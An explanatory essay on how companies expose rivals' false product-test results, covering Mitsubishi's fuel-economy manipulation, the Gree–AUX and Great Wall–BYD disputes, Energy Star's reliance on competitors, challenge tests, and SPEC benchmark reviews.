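The eK Wagon's claimed fuel economy improved every year, but its fuel economy in the government's roller tests got slightly worse. Higuchi describes a vicious circle in which each false figure became the starting point for the next target. By 2014, well before the 2016 car was fully developed, the engineers were planning to invent its coefficient because they knew no real measurement could be so low. Lowering the coefficient from the 0.0069 measured in Japan to 0.0042 would remove 24 newtons of drag at every speed for the 900-kilogram car in the earlier example.

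Every version that the government tested fell short of its declared fuel economy, by 5 to 16 per cent. All of them met the emissions limits, so the cars were legal to drive. But the false figures had improved their official ratings. Sixteen of the 21 versions had appeared to meet Japan's fuel economy standard for 2020, but only three did under the ministry's corrected values.

A government examiner approving the 2015 eK Wagon had told Mitsubishi to stop a much less serious practice, which the company called fuel economy driving. The test driver stayed at the edges of the permitted speed and time to save petrol. The examiner could see only what happened on the rollers. Without this driving style, the 2015 eK Space fell below its fuel economy target, and an engineer made up the difference by lowering the running resistance figure further.

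People inside Mitsubishi had noticed too. In 2005 a new employee gave a presentation recommending a switch to the legal method, and the head of performance testing attended. Anonymous comments in a 2011 staff survey mentioned invented data and false entries in certification documents. The compliance department passed these comments to the departments concerned, and the head of performance testing looked into his own department and reported no problem. In 2014 a technical reviewer advised an engineer not to redraw the curve, but let it pass when the engineer answered that the car would otherwise miss its target. Mitsubishi could ignore warnings like these for years because they came from its own employees, but it could not ignore Nissan, which had its own measurements and sold most of the cars.

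### Mitsubishi's retests

In April 2016 Mitsubishi began remeasuring nine other models it was selling in Japan, this time with the legal coasting method, and cheated again. The ministry explained how in its inspection report of September 2016.

Coasting results vary from run to run with the wind and the state of the track. The government's procedure was to make about five runs and use the middle three, which excluded unusually high and low readings. Mitsubishi instead used a program that selected the three runs with the lowest resistance. In 2012 its engineers had removed the program's limit of ten runs, so a tester could continue until the wind was favorable. Mitsubishi made 33 runs for the RVR, and for the Mirage it reused a value from 2012 that had taken 70 runs. It then tested the cars several times on the rollers and published the best result.

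The government agency explained its procedure to Mitsubishi on 28 April. On 7 May, executives heard that the company was using the three lowest readings, and they did not ask whether this was allowed. The testing department agreed on 9 May to adopt the agency's procedure, but the next day a team measured another RVR in the old way.

The government ran its own tests and found that eight of the nine models fell short of their declared values. On 30 August the ministry asked Mitsubishi to stop selling them until it had corrected the figures. In its September report, the ministry called the company's conduct beyond all reason. That judgment seems fair, since officials were about to check the results. Some of the testers may have believed that the lowest reading was the most accurate, because the company's software had selected it automatically for four years. But that cannot excuse the runs made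 after the government had explained the rule.

The ministry then planned surprise checks while carmakers took their measurements, tests of cars taken from the production line, and new powers to suspend approvals obtained with false data. Previously, a car with a false fuel economy figure had kept its approval, because the safety and emissions rules set no minimum for fuel economy.

### Nissan as customer, partner and rival

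Nissan competed with Mitsubishi for car buyers, but it was also a customer for these minicars and owned half of the venture that planned them. Any carmaker could have bought an eK Wagon and let it coast down a track, but Nissan had two advantages over Suzuki and Daihatsu. Mitsubishi had to answer a complaint from its largest minicar customer, whereas it could have dismissed one from Suzuki as envy. Nissan and Mitsubishi could also look for the cause together.

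The same relationship kept the matter private, and both companies went on selling the cars until 20 April. Some of the five-month delay was reasonable, since a carmaker that gets an odd result should first rule out its own mistakes. But neither company explained in its statement what happened between November and February, before the joint investigation began. Nissan said only that it had found the discrepancies "recently". Once Mitsubishi had admitted the manipulation, Nissan consulted the transport ministry and told its dealers to stop sales. It had little choice by then, because it knew that any more Dayz cars it sold would have a false fuel economy figure.

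Nissan shares some responsibility for the pressure on Mitsubishi's engineers. It proposed the target of 29.0 and had agreed with Mitsubishi from the start that the car should lead its class in fuel economy. The investigators thought Mitsubishi's managers kept raising the target partly because they did not want to disappoint Nissan. There is no sign that Nissan knew how the engineers had met the target. But Nissan sold the cars for more than two years before it reported a discrepancy, and it measured their fuel economy because it was about to design a replacement. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency treated both companies as responsible to buyers, and in January 2017 it ordered them to prevent any repetition of the misleading claims.

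Mitsubishi lost half its market value, about $3.9 billion, in less than a week after its admission, according to Fortune's *Mitsubishi Just Admitted It Used Dodgy Mileage Data for 25 Years* (2016). In October 2016 Nissan paid 237 billion yen for 34 per cent of the company and became its largest shareholder. The only evidence that Nissan exposed Mitsubishi in order to buy it is that the purchase followed the exposure. The scandal also stopped sales of Nissan's own minicars, which Nissan relied on Mitsubishi's factory to build, so Nissan had good reason to keep its supplier in business.

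The purchase changed Nissan's incentives. As the main shareholder, it could demand to see far more of Mitsubishi's records, but it would also bear a third of any loss in Mitsubishi's value if it made something embarrassing public. Close ties between carmakers can even lead to collusion, as they did among German manufacturers over emissions technology.

### Suzuki's method and Nissan's altered reports

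After Mitsubishi's admission, the ministry asked 41 vehicle makers and importers whether they had used improper methods to produce the data behind their approvals. On 18 May 2016 it announced that 40 had reported nothing wrong. The exception was Suzuki, maker of the Wagon R, which Mitsubishi had been trying to beat. Suzuki had also calculated running resistance by an unapproved method, which the ministry said it did to save work. Even if Suzuki's engineers doubted the eK Wagon's figures, this gave them a reason not to question how Mitsubishi had measured them.

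Nissan was among the 40. In September 2017 a scandal broke over its final inspections of finished cars. While checking its factories afterwards, Nissan found further misconduct in its fuel economy and emissions tests on samples of new cars. According to Nissan's account of 26 September 2018, it reported to the ministry on 9 July 2018 that staff had run some of these tests outside the required conditions and had rewritten measured values in the inspection reports.

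This does not make Nissan's 2016 answer a lie, because the ministry had asked about data used to win approval, and the sample tests came later, when the cars left the production line. It also does not weaken the case against Mitsubishi, which rests on the government's own measurements. But when Nissan's engineers found a false figure in another company's car, their own colleagues were altering test reports or would soon begin to. Nissan's internal checks uncovered the alterations. A rival could not have discovered them by testing a Nissan, however thoroughly, because the reports described other cars and had never left the company.

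## Public accusations between Chinese manufacturers: Gree and AUX, Great Wall and BYD

Two Chinese manufacturers reported competitors to the government and announced it on social media, whereas Nissan had raised its doubts about fuel economy with Mitsubishi in private. In June 2019 Gree, China's largest maker of home air conditioners, accused the much smaller AUX of overstating its machines' efficiency. A regulator fined AUX ten months later. In May 2023 Great Wall Motor accused BYD, China's largest maker of electric and hybrid cars, of selling two hybrid models that let too much petrol vapour escape. The authorities have apparently never said whether Great Wall was right.

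### Eight air conditioners

An air conditioner's energy efficiency ratio is the cooling it delivers divided by the electricity it uses, both in watts. In 2019 China required home air conditioners to have a ratio of at least 3.2. Each one also had a label showing its grade, with grade 1 the best.

On 10 June 2019 Gree posted a letter on Weibo, a Chinese social network, claiming that eight AUX models were less efficient than their labels stated. One had a labelled efficiency ratio of 3.59 and a measured ratio of 2.68, according to Caixin's *Gree Accuses Rival of Selling Substandard Products* (2019). A machine with the measured ratio would use about 1,306 watts of electricity to deliver 3,500 watts of cooling, about a third more than the 975 watts implied by the label, and would be illegal to sell under any label.

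Xu (2019) reports in *China's Gree Snitches on Rival Aux After Testing Air-Con Energy Use* that Gree tested AUX machines itself and then had an outside laboratory, the Sichuan Institute of Electron Production Supervision and Inspection, confirm the results. Gree published the institute's eight reports. According to China Daily, they did not give the place of sampling, the sender or the date, which the regulator would need to verify them. Caixin adds that in 2017 the national authority had suspended the institute from inspecting kitchen hoods for several months because it lacked trained staff and equipment. The suspension is weak evidence about the institute's work on air conditioners, but it made the reports easier to attack.

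Gree had commercial reasons to complain. It held 36 per cent of the Chinese market and AUX only 3.2 per cent, but in the first quarter of 2019 AUX's online sales rose by 56 per cent while Gree's fell by 11.6 per cent. The letter appeared eight days before the peak of "618", one of the year's biggest online sales. The companies also had a history of disputes. A court had ordered AUX to pay Gree 46 million yuan for infringing its intellectual property, and AUX had allegedly poached more than 300 people from Gree's research and quality inspection departments.

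### AUX's answer

AUX replied within four hours. It called the letter defamatory and pointed out that Gree was "neither a consumer nor a regulator", according to Yicai Global's *Aux Clashes With Gree Over Aircon Quality Claims, Refers Matter to Police*. It also said it would sue and published sales figures showing its own growth and Gree's decline. The figures were good evidence of Gree's motive but were irrelevant to how much electricity the machines used.

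Two days later AUX made a better argument, saying that market regulators had carried out 29 random checks on 19 of its models since 2016 and that its machines had passed every one. The 19 models included one of the eight that Gree had accused. If one AUX machine in ten had fallen short of its label, the chance of passing 29 independent checks would have been only about 5 per cent (0.9 to the power of 29). But this assumes that the inspectors measured efficiency every time, and they had checked only one of the disputed models. China Daily reported that AUX asked for new tests by officially designated laboratories, so both companies were now asking the regulator to settle the dispute.

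### A fine of 100,000 yuan

The national market regulator had already ordered its local offices to investigate and promised to publish the result. On 10 April 2020 the office in Ningbo, AUX's home city, announced its decision. AUX had labelled its KFR-35GQW/ZC+2 model as grade 2, but tests put it in grade 3. The regulator ordered AUX to correct this and fined it 100,000 yuan, then about $14,000, according to the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2020) (*China Electronics News*).

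This confirmed that AUX had sold a machine with a false label, but the fault was less serious than the worst Gree had alleged. Grade 3 was the lowest grade on sale at the time, so the fined model was still legal, but a machine with a ratio of 2.68 would not have been. The decision named one model, while Gree had accused eight.

Many people thought the fine was absurdly small. At 100,000 yuan, it was the maximum for a false efficiency label under the energy conservation law, which sets a minimum of 50,000. Some experts argued that AUX had also misled consumers in breach of the law against unfair competition, which carries fines of 200,000 to 2 million yuan. Liu Buchen, an industry analyst, told 中国电子报 that the fine should depend on how many mislabelled machines a company had sold and how much it had gained. He still expected AUX to suffer heavily from lost sales and a damaged reputation.

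AUX apologised, offered 1,000 yuan to the buyer of each affected machine and extended free repairs on the batch to ten years. Paying 100 claims would cost the company as much as the fine.

Gree's accusation was also less surprising than AUX suggested. In 2018 a customer had found that a new AUX machine drew 25 watts more than the figure on its label, and in March 2019 Saudi Arabia had blacklisted AUX air conditioners over their energy use. Experts told 中国电子报 that inflated efficiency labels had long been common in the industry. Gree therefore had reason to expect that testing AUX would reveal a problem, though it could have expected the same of many other brands.

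In the month of Gree's letter, seven Chinese ministries published a plan to raise air conditioners' efficiency by 30 per cent within three years. The plan also encouraged manufacturers to check one another. Gree and AUX continued their feud in court. A Ningbo court later ordered Gree to pay AUX for infringing a compressor patent that AUX had bought from Toshiba Carrier, Yicai Global's *Chinese Court Orders Gree to Pay Aux USD263 Million for Patent Infringement* reports. Gree said it would appeal.

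### Petrol vapour from a parked hybrid

The complaint against BYD concerned petrol vapour, which can escape from a car's tank and pollute the air even when the car is parked. Laboratories test for this by parking the car in a sealed chamber, warming and cooling the chamber as the weather would, and measuring how much vapour collects.

A petrol car catches the fuel vapour in a canister of activated carbon. When the engine runs, it draws air through the canister and burns the vapour, which makes room for more. A plug-in hybrid can drive on its battery for days without starting the engine, so the canister may fill and leak. Many makers therefore fit a sealed tank strong enough to hold the vapour under pressure. According to Chen in *Grumpy GWM accuses BYD of test trickery*, the pressure is four to six times that in a petrol car's tank.

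Great Wall said BYD had fitted ordinary unpressurised fuel tanks to the Qin Plus DM-i saloon and the Song Plus DM-i SUV. It sent its complaint to the environment ministry, the industry ministry and the national market regulator on 11 April 2023, and made it public on 25 May, the day BYD launched a new version of another hybrid, the Song Pro. The financial news site Anue thought the timing was hardly a coincidence. Great Wall had waited more than six weeks for the authorities to act, so it may have been impatient as well as opportunistic.

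*BYD's Atmospheric Fuel Tanks Meet China's Emissions Standards, Carmaker Says* (Yicai Global, 2023) cites an engineer at another car company who said an unpressurised tank cost 500 to 1,000 yuan less than a pressurised one. BYD sold about 300,000 Qin Plus hybrids in 2022, so it would have saved 150 to 300 million yuan that year on that model alone. The saving mattered because there was a price war, which Great Wall was losing. Great Wall had sold more than twice as many cars as BYD in 2019, but in 2022 it sold about 1 million and BYD sold 1.86 million.

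BYD did not deny using the tanks. A car with an unpressurised tank can still meet the limit if its maker controls the vapour in another way. On 29 May BYD said it had developed a system that cleared the vapour while generating electricity and maintaining the engine, without using more fuel. The system presumably starts the engine occasionally to burn the vapour and uses the power to charge the battery. BYD said its tanks complied even when a car ran on electricity for long periods. The engineer doubted that an ordinary tank could meet the standard, and said nobody could tell whether BYD had put its patented system into production without taking a car apart.

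### Whose cars were they?

BYD's main reply, which the China Securities Journal (2023) gives in full, was about the cars that Great Wall had tested. Great Wall had bought the cars, kept them and sent them to a laboratory in Tianjin belonging to the China Automotive Technology and Research Center (CATARC), which ran the tests that Great Wall asked for. BYD said that the national standard requires a third party to choose, look after and deliver the cars, and requires the cars to have been run in for 3,000 kilometres. These had covered only 450 to 670. BYD concluded that the report was invalid and that Great Wall could not rely on it. It added that a national body had certified its cars, that officials were welcome to investigate and test them at any time, and that it reserved the right to sue.

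The objection about running in is serious. The chamber collects all hydrocarbon vapour, including fumes from new plastics, tyres and seals. These fumes fade with use, so a nearly new car can give a higher reading than it would a few thousand kilometres later. Whether this could explain Great Wall's result depends on how far the cars exceeded the limit. Outsiders could not judge that, because Great Wall published no evidence with its accusation (Reuters, *Great Wall Motor says rival BYD failing on hybrid emissions*, 2023).

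Custody also matters because a competitor that keeps a car for weeks could loosen a hose, damage a seal or fill the canister with vapour before delivering it, and an honest laboratory would then accurately measure a failure. With an air conditioner, the competitor could let out some of the refrigerant. This would be the reverse of sample switching, since the aim is to make the product fail. Nobody has produced evidence that Great Wall or Gree did this, but neither could easily prove that it hadn't. CATARC could vouch for its measurements, but not for what had happened to the cars beforehand. Gree's laboratory reports, which gave no sender, place or date, were open to the same doubt.

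A competitor can reduce the problem by having a notary or an inspection firm buy, seal and deliver the product. Great Wall could also have driven the cars another 2,500 kilometres, which would have taken little effort compared with the damage that not doing so did to its case. Formal challenge procedures avoid much of the argument because they set in advance who chooses the sample and how to prepare it.

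But a flawed test can still be useful, and BYD was wrong to imply otherwise. Great Wall was asking officials to open an investigation, which takes less evidence than a penalty. The officials could then pick their own cars from a dealer, run them in properly and repeat the test. BYD attacked the report's validity but not its figures, which suggests that the cars had failed.

### Three years without a verdict

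The environment ministry began investigating, but there had been no progress by late May 2023, according to a Caixin report cited in TechNode's *Great Wall Motor accuses BYD over excess emissions in rare public spat* (2023). CATARC said only that it was looking into the matter.

A stricter stage of the emissions standard applied to new cars throughout China from 1 July 2023, according to the environment ministry's notice that May. BYD's factory in Xi'an was reportedly switching to high-pressure tanks before that date (Yang Shihan, *BYD claims all vehicles meet national emissions standards*). The switch is consistent with Great Wall's accusation, but BYD might also have made it to be sure of meeting the new rules, even if its older cars were legal.

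The dispute resumed two years later. On 7 June 2025 Victor Yang, a vice-president of the carmaker Geely, told an industry conference that many companies had taken BYD's cars apart and that Geely's findings were "completely in line" with Great Wall's allegation. He called for "a definitive conclusion" that the public could see, according to TechNode's *Spat between BYD and Great Wall Motor intensifies* (2025). Executives from the carmakers GAC and Changan also backed Great Wall.

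This was weaker support than it sounded. Taking a car apart shows which tank it has, which BYD had never disputed, but only a test in a sealed chamber can show how much vapour escapes. All these companies were also suffering from BYD's price cuts. BYD's head of public relations, Li Yunfei, replied in a post that its unpressurised tanks had complied with the rules when it used them between 2021 and 2023. Someone later deleted the post without explanation.

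Geely's demand makes it fairly clear that no public finding existed by June 2025, and none seems to have appeared since. On 28 August 2026 the industry ministry did name a BYD hybrid in a notice about new-energy cars that differed from their approved specifications (工信部, *2025年度新能源汽车产品生产一致性监督检查公开曝光一批典型案例*, 2026). When running without drawing down its battery, the car used more fuel than BYD had declared. The Economic Observer (2026) identified it as the Qin L DM-i, a different model from the two that Great Wall had reported, and the notice did not mention tanks or vapour. The notice also named a Geely factory, whose small electric car had a wheelbase that differed from the declared length by more than 1 per cent.

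The day before, four government departments had begun a year-long campaign of vehicle checks, including surprise visits to factories and test laboratories. On 15 October they met more than 30 carmakers to press for more rigorous testing, according to Global Times' *BYD apologizes over wheel rim mix-up in flagship EVs, offers free replacements*. Inspectors who arrive unannounced and choose which cars to test can avoid the kind of dispute over custody of the cars that stalled Great Wall's complaint, but nothing suggests that they have reopened that complaint.

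### Why AUX got a verdict and BYD did not

Part of the difference is technical. The regulator could check AUX's label by measuring one ratio on a machine it chose. The amount of vapour a BYD car releases depends on how long the engine has been off and when the control system starts it, so officials might get different results from different driving patterns. Gree had also published figures that a regulator could check in public, and the regulator had committed to announcing the outcome.

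An adverse finding would also have had wider consequences for BYD than for AUX. AUX was a small company that could correct a label and compensate the buyers of one batch. BYD's Qin and Song were among the best-selling cars in China, and the authorities had approved both. A finding against them would have raised questions about how they had passed and what to do with the hundreds of thousands already on the road. American highway officials faced a similar problem with Trinity's guardrails, but they ordered new crash tests and published the results.

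The Chinese authorities may have found nothing wrong and closed the case, so the silence does not prove that they were protecting BYD. But if they had cleared BYD, the company would have had strong reason to publicise the result, especially when Geely challenged it in 2025. Li's reported answer cited no official clearance.

The uncertainty also hurt Great Wall's shares, which fell by 7.3 per cent in Hong Kong on the day it publicly accused BYD. BYD's fell by 5.4 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *Great Wall Motor, BYD Sink After Chinese Auto Giants Clash*.

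## Schemes that make rivals the checkers: energy labels and computer benchmarks

Gree and Great Wall tested their competitors' products on their own initiative. Some certifiers rely on companies to do this, or give them a formal role in checking one another's results. The American energy label Energy Star relied on companies to check their competitors' products for years, until government auditors got a petrol-powered alarm clock approved.

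### A label that relied on competitors

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Energy Star in 1992 as a voluntary label for efficient computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy joined as a partner in 1996. By 2009 more than 2,400 manufacturers had qualified over 40,000 models. The label was valuable to manufacturers because federal agencies generally had to buy labelled products and the government had set aside nearly $300 million for rebates to households that bought labelled appliances.

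For most products, a manufacturer could get the Energy Star label by filling in a form. A refrigerator maker only had to state its own energy figures and certify that they met the criteria, although a maker of compact fluorescent bulbs had to submit results from an accredited independent laboratory. According to *Energy Star Program* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office, officials largely relied on manufacturers and others to report products that broke the rules. The officials said that some companies tested their competitors' products. The trade magazine *Twice* attributes the reliance on outside reports to the Department of Energy's limited budget.

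### LG's ice makers

The best-known complaint concerned refrigerators made by the South Korean company LG, and it depended on the meaning of "inoperative". The federal test for a refrigerator's electricity use requires an automatic ice maker to be inoperative. The Department of Energy took this to mean that the ice maker should be on but not making ice, as when its bin is full. LG tested its refrigerators with the ice maker switched off.

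The difference hardly mattered while ice makers sat in the freezer. Around 2006 manufacturers began selling refrigerators with French doors, a freezer at the bottom and an ice dispenser in the door, so people could get ice without bending down. The ice maker now sat in the warmer upper compartment or its door, and ducts had to carry cold air up to it. Water condensed on the walls around the ducts, so many manufacturers added electric heaters to keep them dry. In some designs the heaters and related parts used a lot of electricity whenever the ice maker was on, even if it was not making ice, and a test with the ice maker off did not measure that electricity.

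According to the Department of Energy's *Defendants’ Brief in Opposition to Plaintiff LG Electronics’ Motion* (2009), federal law allowed a typical refrigerator of this type to use 685 kilowatt-hours a year, and the Energy Star limit was 20 per cent lower, at 548. In August 2008 LG admitted to the department that one of its models used nearly twice the Energy Star limit when the ice maker was on. For a refrigerator of typical size, that would be close to 1,100 kilowatt-hours a year, which is also well above the legal maximum.

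LG and the department settled in November 2008. LG withdrew ten of its own models from the programme, along with similar ones it made for the Kenmore brand. It offered owners a free modification and payments for the extra electricity for up to 14 years. In return, the department agreed that, until further notice, LG could test the modified refrigerators with two of the ice maker's heaters off, because the models might otherwise have failed the legal standard too. The department expected this to last a few months, while LG designed better models.

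A year later LG was still using the exception. Independent laboratories reported that, with the heaters on, some of its models used 20 to 35 per cent more energy than LG had declared, and a laboratory working for the department confirmed that some exceeded the Energy Star limit and even the legal limit. The department withdrew the exception on 10 November 2009, and LG sued in December. The order it challenged required LG to take the label off about 40,000 refrigerators by 20 January, according to Bates (2010) in *LG Electronics U.S.A. v. Department of Energy*. The Department of Energy's *US District Court Upholds DOE's Action Against LG* reports that the judge refused to suspend the order. LG was still paying owners in 2015, when it and the department revised their agreement, according to the Department of Energy's *Support Energy Star Enforcement*.

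It is less clear that LG had cheated. In court the Department of Energy argued that it had always read "inoperative" as "on but not making ice", and that most manufacturers in the industry's trade association agreed. But its press release on the settlement, *DOE Reaches Agreement with LG Electronics, USA, On Refrigerator Energy Matter* (2008), had called LG's method "a common approach" to the test. The wording may have been a courtesy to a company that had just agreed to pay its customers. A slide at a department meeting in September 2008 also said that the ice maker should be off, although an official corrected it on the spot, with LG's representatives in the room.

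An honest engineer could therefore have misread the rule. It is harder to see how LG could have thought its figure described a refrigerator in ordinary use, since the company itself compared the test conditions to the home of a customer away on holiday. After the autumn of 2008, LG also knew how the department read the rule, though it could still point to its written exception.

### Who reported LG

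Plambeck and Taylor write that Whirlpool, LG's American competitor, identified the conditions in which LG's refrigerators performed badly and so prompted the department to act. GAO mentions only "complaints raised by competitors". The department told the court that it had become aware of allegations and test data in 2008, but did not name their source.

Whirlpool did not publicly claim credit. When the settlement was announced, it welcomed the decision and said it knew "through our own testing" that its French-door refrigerators were the most efficient on sale, according to Reliable Plant's *Whirlpool applauds DOE action on energy consumption*. To know that, it would almost certainly have had to test competitors' refrigerators. Whirlpool later wrote to the department supporting the department's reading of the rule, and the department used the letter against LG in court.

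The department probably examined LG's claims because a competitor complained, and Whirlpool is the most likely competitor. Twice instead reports that an investigation by the magazine Consumer Reports prompted the examination, but the dates make this unlikely. According to Consumer Reports (2010), its investigation appeared in October 2008, but LG had admitted the high energy use to the department in August. The magazine could have passed on its findings before publishing them.

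According to Plambeck and Taylor, a rival found a weakness that the official test did not cover. The department said that the test did cover it and that LG had applied the test wrongly. Either way, a clerk checking LG's form would have found nothing odd, because the number on it was plausible. Whirlpool's engineers knew roughly how much electricity the heaters needed, because they also had to work out how to get ice into the door.

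Whirlpool's own refrigerators later came under suspicion. In April 2010 the Department of Energy asked for the test data behind one model after receiving information that it might exceed the legal limit, according to its notice, *Whirlpool* (2010). The notice does not identify the informant. In July 2011 the department told Whirlpool that a refrigerator sold under its KitchenAid brand did not meet the Energy Star requirement, and in September it referred the case to the EPA (Department of Energy, 2011). The department had found this through its own testing programme. Neither case is evidence that Whirlpool was wrong about LG.

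### The petrol-powered alarm clock

Starting in June 2009, GAO's investigators tested how easily they could get the Energy Star label for products that did not exist. They invented four companies, each with a website and a rented mailbox, and submitted 20 products with made-up energy figures. The program approved 15 and rejected two. The investigators withdrew the other three because they had not received a decision.

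One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and listed a refrigerator within 24 hours. It also accepted a heat pump without questioning the claim that it was more efficient than any product on its list. Real companies then contacted two of the invented firms, hoping to buy their products.

Energy Star required independent verification of only four of the 20 products. For two of them, the programme had chosen the firm that did the checking, so the investigators could not choose or impersonate the checker, and the check stopped them. For another, they got round the requirement by simply declaring that the product met a safety standard for ozone.

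Officials replied that competitors' vigilance and tests of products bought in shops kept the label reliable after approval. GAO had not examined either safeguard, and its fake products could not have tested them, because a competitor cannot buy and test a refrigerator that does not exist. The investigation showed that almost anything could get the label, but not how long a real product with false figures would have kept it. The EPA's inspector general had found no evidence in 2007 that self-certification worked, and Consumer Reports had made the same complaint in 2008 about leaving enforcement to competitors.

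The two agencies changed the procedure within weeks. Wald and Kaufman (2010), in *U.S. Tightens Requirements for Energy Star Certification*, report that approvals would no longer be automatic and that a staff member would review each application. The Department of Energy had already set up an enforcement team in October 2009, and by the following spring the two agencies had acted against 35 manufacturers, according to American City & County's *EPA, DOE announce new steps to strengthen Energy Star*.

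The larger change made manufacturers pay an outside party to test their products. Energy Star's *Refrigerators and Freezers Program Requirements V5.0* requires refrigerator makers to take part in verification testing through an EPA-recognised certification body, and lets the agencies run their own tests. A researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told Plambeck and Taylor that some companies left the programme because of the new requirement.

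Competitors had a reason to test a popular, expensive refrigerator from a major manufacturer, but much less reason to test an obscure dehumidifier. The LG complaint is therefore weak evidence that competitors were checking enough and that the agencies overreacted. A label on 40,000 models needs some protection for the ones that no competitor cares about. The label also depends on shoppers' trust, and by the spring of 2010 newspapers had reported on the alarm clock.

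### Challenge tests

A challenge test is a more formal way to use competitors as checkers. A company in a certification scheme can demand a retest of a product that another participant has certified. In the United States, the trade associations for home appliances (AHAM) and for air conditioning and heating equipment (AHRI) have both run such schemes. The challenger identifies the model and the rating it disputes, and an independent laboratory repeats the standard test. The loser usually pays for the test. If the product fails, its maker normally has to correct the rating or stop claiming certification for it.

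In a well-designed challenge, the challenger never handles the product, so the maker cannot object to its condition, as BYD did with the BYD cars that Great Wall had tested.

Making the loser pay also discourages companies from challenging at random. Suppose a test costs $10,000. A company that is 80 per cent sure its competitor's air conditioner will fail expects to pay $2,000. If it is only 25 per cent sure, it expects to pay $7,500. A company will therefore usually run a private test first and challenge only if it finds a problem. But a small company may not be able to risk even a modest bill, or the cost of a private test that finds nothing.

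A challenge test repeats the official procedure, so it would not have caught the Barclay cigarette. It would not have settled the LG dispute either unless someone had first decided what "inoperative" meant, because LG and Whirlpool would have given the laboratory different instructions. AHAM, the manufacturers' trade association, had written the disputed clause about ice makers, which the department later adopted.

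### Benchmarks that competitors review

Computer makers let competitors check results earlier, before publication. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) produces benchmarks for comparing computers, and its members include companies whose machines and chips compete in the rankings. A committee of members reviews submitted results before SPEC posts them online, so a competitor's engineer may be among the first to read them.

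MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for the equipment used to train and run AI models, has a similar system. Companies submitting results in the same round can inspect one another's submissions, including the code, and raise objections before publication. A committee that includes the submitters considers the objections, and a company may have to correct or withdraw its result. Leaderboards that rank the AI models themselves generally have no such review stage.

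SPEC's rules for its CPU 2017 benchmark require a company to disclose, along with its score, the machine's hardware, software, power settings and the options it used to tune performance. A competitor can use these details to repeat the test or spot a forbidden setting. SmithKline had no such details about the tests on the Dyazide copies.

But competitors' reviews missed a problem in CPU 2017 for a long time. In early 2024 SPEC attached a warning to more than 2,000 results for servers with Intel's Xeon processors, according to ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization*. The site raised its count to more than 2,500 the next day in *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, and later reports put the number at about 2,600.

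The problem lay in Intel's compiler, the program that translates human-written code into processor instructions. A good compiler rearranges code to make it run faster, and buyers benefit if this also speeds up their own programs. Intel's compiler contained a rearrangement that worked on one part of the benchmark, the document converter Xalan. In its note on one of the results, which dates from March 2023, SPEC states that the compiler used prior knowledge of the benchmark's code and data to make a change of "narrow applicability". A buyer running other software would probably not get the same improvement.

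Xalan is one of ten programs in this part of the benchmark, and SPEC combines their scores with a geometric mean (the tenth root of their product). If a compiler doubled the speed of Xalan and changed nothing else, the overall score would rise by about 7 per cent, since 2^(1/10) is about 1.07. A trick that targets one program could therefore produce a modest, believable gain in the overall score.

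Neowin's *Intel again accused of faking true CPU performance* wrongly describes the results as removed. SPEC left them in its database "for historical reference" and said it would publish no more results that used the optimisation. It could do this without accusing Intel of lying, because the companies had disclosed which compiler they used and the dispute was over whether the compiler's method was fair.

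It is unclear whether a competitor found the problem. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* reports that an internal SPEC audit uncovered it. Neowin notes that AMD, Intel's main competitor in server processors, did not make the accusation, and credits the technology site Phoronix with noticing SPEC's warning. But competitors belong to SPEC, so someone from a rival company could have raised the matter internally.

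Reviewers had let the optimisation through more than 2,000 times, perhaps partly because Intel's customers shared the benefit. One of the flagged results was for a Dell server. Many of Dell's competitors also sell machines with Intel processors and could use the same compiler, so their reviewers had little reason to object. AMD did have a reason, but its engineers would first have had to work out what the compiler was doing to one program out of ten.

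### When testing a rival pays

Plambeck and Taylor built a mathematical model of when companies will test one another's products. Each company decides how much to spend on making its own product comply with a standard and how much on testing each competitor's. A company that finds a violation reports it, and the regulator takes the product off the market. The remaining companies can then charge more because fewer goods are for sale, which gives them a reason to test.

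For companies that are all alike, the model gives a simple condition. They test one another only if

quality × quantity² × detection gain > 1

Quality is the most any buyer would pay for the product. Quantity is each company's output as a share of all potential buyers. The detection gain is how much the first dollar spent on testing increases the chance of catching a violation. Quantity appears twice because removing a competitor raises the price in proportion to the competitor's output, and the tester earns that higher price on every unit it sells. The model sets the total number of potential buyers to one, so to work in dollars, one must also multiply the left side by the actual number of buyers.

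Suppose there are a million potential buyers of refrigerators, and the most they would pay is spread evenly between nothing and $1,000. Two companies have each made 400,000 refrigerators. To sell all 800,000, they must charge $200 each. If the regulator blocks one company's refrigerators, the other can sell its 400,000 at $600 each and take in $240 million instead of $80 million, so removing the competitor is worth $160 million to it.

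Suppose also that the first $100,000 of testing gives a 1 per cent chance of detecting a violation if there is one. The table shows the expected gain for three competitors. The weaker brand in the last row has also made 400,000 refrigerators, but the most any buyer would pay for one is $50.

| Competitor | Price increase if it is blocked | Extra revenue | Chance that its product violates the standard | Expected gain from $100,000 of testing |
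|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong brand, certain violation | $400 | $160 million | 100% | $1.6 million |
| Strong brand, probably compliant | $400 | $160 million | 5% | $80,000 |
| Weak brand, certain violation | $20 | $8 million | 100% | $80,000 |

Testing pays only in the first row, where each dollar spent returns $16. In the second row the competitor is too likely to be innocent, and in the last row it is certainly guilty but removing it would gain the tester little. The example ignores any extra that shoppers would pay for a product they expect to comply, and the risk that the regulator will block the tester's own product before the tester can benefit from the higher price.

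### What the model predicts

The weak brand in the last row is one of the main problems in the model. A company whose products competitors do not test has no reason to spend anything on compliance. It even gains from the scheme, because better-known companies force one another off the market and prices rise. The model predicts that relying on competitors can attract more such companies. Plambeck told Smith that she was worried about American rules that exempt small manufacturers from independent testing for some safety standards, since competitors are unlikely to test those manufacturers either.

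In the model, official testing can replace competitors' testing instead of adding to it. If the regulator is already likely to catch a violation, a company gains less by looking for it too. Suppose competitors' tests would catch 30 per cent of violations, and the regulator starts a programme that would catch 10 per cent by itself. The companies then cut their own testing until the two together catch 30 per cent. Compliance stays the same, and the public has paid for tests that the companies would have done more cheaply.

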